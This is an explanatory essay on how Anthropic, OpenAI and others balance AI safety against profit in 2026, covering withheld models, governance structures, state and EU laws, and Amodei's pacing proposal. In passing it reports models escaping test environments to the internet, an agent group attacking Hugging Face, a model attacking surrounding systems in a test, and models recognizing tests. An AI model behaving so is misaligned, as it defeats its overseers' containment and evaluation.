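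In April 2026, Anthropic did not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict the model, because the company had left hacking out of the policy's risk categories when it rewrote the policy in February.

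The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On June 9, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore delayed general sales by about two months, giving defenders that time to prepare.

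OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped running its most advanced models on research computers in any work that could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted each project once that project met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success.

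On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability.

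OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from holding back the company's largest reinforcement learning run until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but judged the safeguards good enough for release, and it has since put the model on sale.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some idea of what the safety work achieved. In one test, the company gave models very hard hacking exercises and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. The previous model, with its usual safeguards removed, tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model. These improvements weren't all due to the pause, because some of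 the work had begun long before it. Models have also become better at recognizing tests, so Astra's perfect score in the first test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Not For Private Gain gives OpenAI credit for slowing down but objects to how it did so. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was supposed to write rules for Critical models before any model reached that level. It hadn't, so it had to improvise Astra's safeguards while a valuable model was waiting for release. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed a broader approach and said it would revise the framework.

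OpenAI's safety committee, which is part of its nonprofit's board and can stop releases, has also held models back. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had slowed releases on many other occasions. He said the company had never resisted. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays were costly.

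### Ratings, staff and spending

For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute had eight outside experts grade the safety practices of eight AI companies on 35 indicators, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep far more capable AI under human control.

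SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well each company's published policies would manage risk. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

Both sets of ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite and the Hugging Face attack. Both also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that publishes a detailed policy scores better than one that takes the same precautions without describing them. OpenAI restarted the tests in July despite its good written policies. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stricter AI regulation, although the outside experts chose the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both sets of ratings. The order of the other companies is less certain, because Google DeepMind comes just behind the leaders in the first set but below Meta in the second.

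Safety spending and staffing would be harder to fake than policies, but developers publish little about either. The clearest recent figure is in OpenAI's August account. Monitoring its models during training and tests uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, so a test that needs $1 million of computing needs about $200,000 more for monitoring. The 20% figure from 2023 was a share of all the computing power the company had secured, so the two aren't comparable. The August figure shows that OpenAI now spends a substantial amount on a safeguard that it didn't apply to the tests behind the July attack.

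The best-known figure on safety staffing comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. This is one person's count, and it depends on whose work qualifies. An engineer who makes ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests also works on safety, but customers and courts already encourage that work.

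Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, and Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish what it spends on its safety committee. Either step would give outsiders a number to check each year.

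### Why this record can't prove motive

Outsiders see only some of what companies decide. If a developer quietly cancels eight risky releases and goes ahead with two, one of which causes harm, the public sees the harm but not the cancellations. The public learned about the safety committee's two delays only because Kolter had to testify in court. Companies can also keep their failures quiet. OpenAI's models had been reaching the open internet from their test environment since May, but outsiders learned this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

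Caution can also be good business. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut back its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Anthropic gave up government revenue but gained customers, though people outside the company can't tell whether it expected this.

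The restrictions on Mythos and Astra also had commercial advantages. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising for the company's next model. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and another escape would have alarmed investors as well as regulators.

An executive who sincerely believed that a careful company must keep competing would have rewritten Anthropic's policy in much the same way as one who wanted the revenue, so loosening the promise doesn't prove greed.

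A rough calculation shows how little a single decision can reveal about whether a company puts safety or profit first. Suppose someone thinks the two are equally likely. If a safety-first company would restrict a model like Mythos 90% of the time and a profit-first company 60% of the time, seeing the restriction should raise the probability of "safety first" only from 50% to 60%. If a safety-first company would take some other action 90% of the time and a profit-first company just 10% of the time, seeing that action would raise the probability to 90%. One such action would be withholding a popular model for a year without telling anyone, but outsiders would probably never hear about it.

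## Company structures meant to restrain the profit motive

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some of the legal power to overrule executives on when to release a model to people who are supposed to put the public's interest ahead of profit. Outsiders can find out who holds that power, though they can rarely prove why an executive released or delayed a model.

At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Suppose a chief executive wants to test a finished model for three more months, at a cost of $5 billion in lost sales. Courts rarely second-guess business decisions, so the directors can agree to the delay if they think it will help the company in the long run. But shareholders who disagree can elect new directors, who can fire the chief executive and release the model.

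### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, as is OpenAI's main business. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

The board decides how much weight each interest gets (Claims Journal, 2026). It could approve the three-month delay for the public's sake or refuse it for the shareholders' sake, and a court would probably accept either decision if the directors had informed themselves properly. The law therefore protects a board that wants to be careful but does little to make a careless board reconsider.

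Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting this balance. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack can't sue on this ground, so the public has to rely on shareholders, who would usually bear the cost of more caution. Shareholders can also vote to give up the company's status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI began with that status and dropped it in 2024.

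### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, and the nonprofit kept full control of the business. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

A fund that invested $10 million on those terms could collect up to $1 billion. If its share of OpenAI's profits came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $4 billion. The cap worked like a windfall clause with a rate of 100%, twice the top rate that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

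In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and abolished the profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. It had reportedly held about 2% before, plus the right to all profit above the caps, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI has not disclosed how high the caps were by then, so the table assumes that everyone else's caps totaled $1 trillion.

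| Total profit paid out over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the foundation does better without the cap until OpenAI's lifetime profit reaches about $1.35 trillion. Above that, the foundation gets 26 cents of each extra dollar, where the old rule would have given it the whole dollar. The change helps the foundation if OpenAI's profits are like those of other very large companies, but costs it trillions if AI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, which is the situation the cap was meant for. The foundation's percentage will also shrink if OpenAI issues new shares to other investors.

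The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of additional shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the warrant would pay off at a valuation of roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the foundation a reason to favor speed, even though it also decides whether to halt a dangerous release.

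### What the nonprofit kept

Under OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, the nonprofit would have become a separate charity for health care, education and science, with a minority stake in the company and no say over safety. OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, and the attorneys general of those states oversee charities there. They secured 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to the restructuring.

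On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must now consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they balance the two, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do. The campaigners regret that the stricter rule does not cover lobbying, since a company can also increase the risk to the public by persuading politicians to weaken a safety law.

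The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets.

Shareholders can remove directors too, but only with a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, the other shareholders would need 90% of the remaining votes to pass it.

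Unlike the ordinary Delaware rule, this arrangement lets public officials enforce the mission. The attorneys general can sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting it, and senior executives must be available every quarter to meet with the attorneys general's offices.

The nonprofit also gave up a good deal of power. It was supposed to govern AGI once OpenAI built it, and because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. It now has only its safety powers and its control over appointments.

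OpenAI's Charter also commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general made the new company adopt the Charter as its principles. But OpenAI didn't write this promise into its certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to be legally binding.

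The effect of the rule about considering only the mission also depends on how the mission is worded. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The legal effect may be small, because the mission is still to benefit humanity and an AI disaster would not do that. But without that word, a director can more easily argue that releasing a useful model sooner serves the mission.

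### The first year of the new structure

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 provisions of the agreements and judged OpenAI compliant, or presumably compliant, with 13. It rated three as possible breaches: the duty to consider only the mission when deciding safety issues, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most directors be independent.

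Its main complaint was that the two boards have almost the same members. Every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sits on the company's board. A director might discuss a launch while responsible for the company's revenue, then have to review the same launch without considering revenue. OpenAI had until late October to name another director who serves only the nonprofit, and had not done so by September. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

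The campaigners also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the company. The safety committee consists of part-time directors, who need help to check what engineers tell them about a model. The nonprofit has hired people to give money away. OpenAI said it expected the nonprofit to spend at least $1 billion in a year; $1 billion is less than 1% of the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, has described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

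The campaigners opposed the restructuring. There could also be staff without public evidence of them, because the agreement on what the company provides to the nonprofit is secret. OpenAI could answer the question in its first annual report on its progress toward the mission, due around the end of October. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published that report or a reply to the critique.

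Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, had sued, claiming that its leaders betrayed the charity. The case went to trial in spring 2026 but has not undone the restructuring. In September, the foundation still had its powers, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public. The trial did give outsiders sworn testimony from directors, including Taylor's description of the nonprofit and Kolter's account of the two releases his committee formally delayed.

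### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, separated voting rights from financial rights by creating five classes of stock. It then sold shares of one class to the public at $83 each. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the sale closed in November 2026. The public sale and a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies together raised nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion.

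| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
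| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects three directors and decides ordinary shareholder proposals. The co-founders win it whenever most of them agree, and Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If the co-founders can't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share of the vote expires once the group has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days.

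Public shareholders would then control the general vote, but they couldn't replace the board quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms. The trust would keep electing the majority of directors because its share doesn't expire.

The trust has up to five trustees, who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The current four are the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and they choose their own successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks more like a body for good governance than one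 for AI safety.

The trust's right to elect a majority of the board doesn't guarantee that it has one. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops from early October 2026, found that one of the four board seats the trust fills was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. A chief executive who disagreed with the trust's directors could have won the vote.

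Anthropic also gave about 5% of its stock to its own Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion. Both sums are far larger than anything either company has offered for displaced workers, but neither company has promised to spend them on helping those workers.

### Who can change or overrule the trust

The trust had less power when Anthropic set it up. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust would also get advance notice of certain major decisions.

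Critics doubted that even a majority would give the trust much power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the rules for doing so. In June 2026, Gioino reported in *Harvard Law* a warning that Anthropic was about to sell the public "a safety mission Wall Street can veto".

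The founders' share greatly reduces that danger, because outside investors can't win a general vote while it exists. The amended charter that loops examined also contained no way for other shareholders to overrule the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the consent of both the trust and a large majority of shareholders. Any other way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private until filing it with its prospectus in October.

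Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says they cover specified protections. If Mowshowitz is right, the employees are the main check on founders who want to get rid of an inconvenient trust. Many employees joined because they care about safety, but many also own stock that would fall if the company stopped selling its best model.

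Outside shareholders have little chance of defending the trust in court. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that they must hold at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own, for a year before suing and throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the sale, with about a third of the stock in nonvoting shares, a 10% stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could still sue over the general duty to balance interests, but that duty leaves the board wide discretion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the trust agreement.

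### Who can stop a profitable release

Suppose the chief executive wants to release the model from the earlier example, which would bring in $5 billion over three months, but the safety staff want more tests.

| Company | Who could stop the release | Who could remove them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company | The board | Shareholders, by majority vote |
| OpenAI | The safety committee | The nonprofit's board |
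| OpenAI | The company's board | The nonprofit, or two-thirds of shareholders within the yearly limit |
| Anthropic | The board | The trust, for four directors; the general vote, for three |
| Anthropic | The trust, in one situation | The other trustees, who decide on reappointment |

OpenAI's safety committee could halt the release, and investors couldn't vote its members off the nonprofit's board. A member removed from the company's board by shareholders could still sit on the committee. The greater risk is that the committee never objects, because every member except Kolter also helps to run the business and none is known to have staff.

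At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, normally decide whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate. The four directors elected by the trust could outvote the founders' side and, if necessary, replace the chief executive, but they would first have to know there was a problem. The board has a safety and risk committee to help them find out, and both its members are trust-elected directors.

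The trust has a direct say in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival systems already pose much of the same risk. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. This requirement is valuable because it applies when a careless rival is pressing ahead, a case in which Anthropic no longer promises to delay. But it is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has rewritten several times.

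Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes Anthropic's trust as able to stop company decisions, while Anthropic says the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if a few specific decisions need the trust's approval and it otherwise acts through the directors it elects. Trustees who objected to a model's release could replace those directors, but the model might be on sale before the new directors met.

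Both structures work better when the chief executive wants to wait. Anthropic's investors can't outvote founders who accept a $5 billion loss, and OpenAI's directors can tell angry shareholders that the law forbade them to consider the money. Stopping a chief executive who wants to go ahead is much harder, because the part-time overseers have to be well informed and willing to fight.

### Whether the money wins anyway

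In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business outright, with more legal power than the OpenAI Foundation has now. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted him to be candid. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

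The dispute wasn't about a particular release, and the board explained itself badly. But its legal control gave it little power once the staff and computing resources could go elsewhere. Many employees also had a financial stake in the outcome because they were about to sell some of their shares.

Companies can also change their structure when it makes raising money harder. OpenAI dropped its profit cap after six years, when it needed investors who wanted ordinary shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but each held about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, so the remaining 20% would still be worth about $4 billion per founder. The founders may keep their good intentions, but they still have a large financial stake in the company.

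Suppliers can put pressure on a company even if they have no votes. Zinner explains that Anthropic's contracts determine when it can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent, though there is no sign that a supplier has used these rights to influence the company. Sharma proposes that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $17 billion in an average 90 days. The $117 billion from the share sale would cover more than a year of payments at that rate, which makes a pause easier to afford.

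The attorneys general's negotiations with OpenAI are the best evidence that legal powers can override commercial interests. OpenAI had proposed giving its nonprofit a stake reportedly worth $30 billion and no role in safety. The nonprofit ended up with a $130 billion stake and the power to halt releases. Part of the increase reflects OpenAI's rising value, but the nonprofit's share of the company also rose, from somewhere between 9% and 19% to 26%. OpenAI was in a hurry to restructure and the attorneys general could have sued, so they were able to win terms that investors wouldn't have offered.

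OpenAI's safety committee has also used its powers. The two delays that Kolter described are better evidence than a clause nobody has ever invoked, even though their length is secret. Neither Anthropic's trust nor the directors it elected are publicly known to have stopped a release over the founders' objections. The trust has less of a record than OpenAI's committee, though its legal position looks stronger.

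OpenAI has yet to confirm that its foundation will keep its power over directors and releases after the company's planned share sale. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, secured their control before outside shareholders arrived. The OpenAI foundation would have to consent to any reduction in its special voting rights, and it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting.

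## Laws and agreements that change the incentives

A company whose overseers can delay a risky model still has to worry about rivals that release theirs. A rule that binds every developer removes much of that worry. In the two-company game, a law that made both companies wait would raise what each gets from 34 to 48. A company can therefore sincerely support a law that forces it to do what it won't do alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game of this kind.

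Such a law works only if the expected fine is larger than what a company gains by breaking it. Rushing gains a company 23 in that game, so any fine above 23 is enough if inspectors notice every violation. If they notice half of violations, the fine has to exceed 46, and if they notice one in ten, it has to exceed 230. That is more than twice the whole prize and probably more than the company could pay, so better inspection would then do more good than a bigger fine.

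The law also has to cover nearly every developer. In Gan's model, three racing developers face a 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 68% if one of them cuts its capability research from 50% to 10% of its computing power, and to 52% if all three do.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow the rate at which models improve, but not to stop training them. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

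His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access employees have, so the evaluators could check whether a company keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this is legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

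In November, Amodei outlined a federal law and listed what Anthropic had begun to do without one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The law would require developers to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

| | What Anthropic is doing alone | What the law would require of everyone |
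| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Employee-like access at every frontier developer |
| Wait before a new model helps build its successors | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first, or longer if an agency decides |
| Releases | Holds back new frontier models until its misuse filters improve | Mandatory testing, with government power to block a model |
| Overall pace | Delays pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January | A limit on how fast the whole industry advances |

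Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) points out that 14 days is much less than Amodei recommends for the law, and interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. This fits the two-company game, which predicts that a company will take the cheaper steps alone but the expensive ones only if its rivals do too.

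The forecasting group whose worked example Gan used has estimated how much delay each measure would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calculates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay it by about four weeks. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are middle estimates from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low.

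Even the legal version therefore falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In Gan's model, a common rule that delayed the finish by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

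### Whether the industry should set its own pace

Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the September essay. Musk's three-word reply became the title of Brewster (2026), *'Dario is right'*. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*).

A social media post is not binding, but OpenAI did act. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its models got around security safeguards and reached the internet. In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

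Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own rules. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry pays evaluators enough to prevent this, they will depend on the companies they check. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

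METR's work at Anthropic so far gives each side some support. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares while warning about this kind of acceleration. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR can't order the company to change anything.

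In his November essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that defects can endanger the public. He and Karpf therefore agree that evaluators need legal backing, but they still disagree about how much influence Anthropic should have over the content of the law.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. Its title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, uses the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

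- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might follow, but it creates no legal duties or penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Amodei called it only "a start". Amazon, which also trains large models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

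Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up. It could reduce the danger in other ways. If the audits led every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4%.

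The 54% is so high partly because developers in the model respond to better safety by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing. That would leave no computing for customers, which no real company could afford, so the model probably exaggerates the response. It also doesn't measure how well the audits would work. These numbers don't affect the conclusion that a safety audit leaves the reward for being first unchanged.

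### What the laws require and what a breach costs

| Rule | What it asks of a frontier developer | What a breach can cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | Reputation only |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
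| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, and the EU can order a model off the market |
| US pre-release access | Let the government examine a model up to 30 days before release | No fixed penalty, but the government has blocked models |

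The American fines are tiny compared with what a developer could gain by breaking the rules. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the earlier example, a company would lose $5 billion in sales by testing a model for three more months, so a $3 million fine would hardly affect its decision on whether to run those tests.

SB 53 probably does more through publicity than through enforcement. It makes the promises in a developer's safety framework enforceable and protects employees who report dangers. But the developer can lawfully rewrite an inconvenient framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

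The EU can impose much larger fines. For Anthropic, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion at the third-quarter rate. That is still less than the $5 billion, but losing the European market could cost far more. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Act's duties on the most capable models raise safety standards for all their developers at once, which voluntary promises can't guarantee.

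The EU loosened other parts of the Act in 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment also banned apps that digitally undress people in photographs. The ban took effect in December 2026, almost a year after Grok users had made millions of such images.

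The US government has the least formal rule but has imposed the largest immediate cost. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for voluntary access and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. If those models brought in a fifth of Anthropic's sales, the withdrawal would have cost the company about $700 million at its third-quarter sales rate. OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

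A power like this can stop a dangerous model, but companies can't plan around it, and officials could use it against those they dislike. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block training as well as releases, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so weak.

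None of these rules limits how fast developers may improve their models, so Amodei's waiting period would need a new law. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects President Trump to veto any regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

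### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

Without a new law, developers could try to agree among themselves to pause, but that might be illegal under existing law. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause looks like an agreement to stop making and selling products, which would limit output.

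The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. A company that pauses alone runs little risk because it has made no agreement with other developers. Developers could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would order a pause when a model failed a test. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A formal agreement among the developers is the riskiest, because a plaintiff would use the commitments, inspections and penalties that make it effective as evidence in court.

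Safety might not be a good enough defense if AI developers are sued under antitrust law for agreeing to a pause. In 1978, an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks judges might see an AI catastrophe differently, but a company that lost would owe three times the damages, so if a pause cost customers $2 billion, the developers could owe $6 billion. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials had promised not to.

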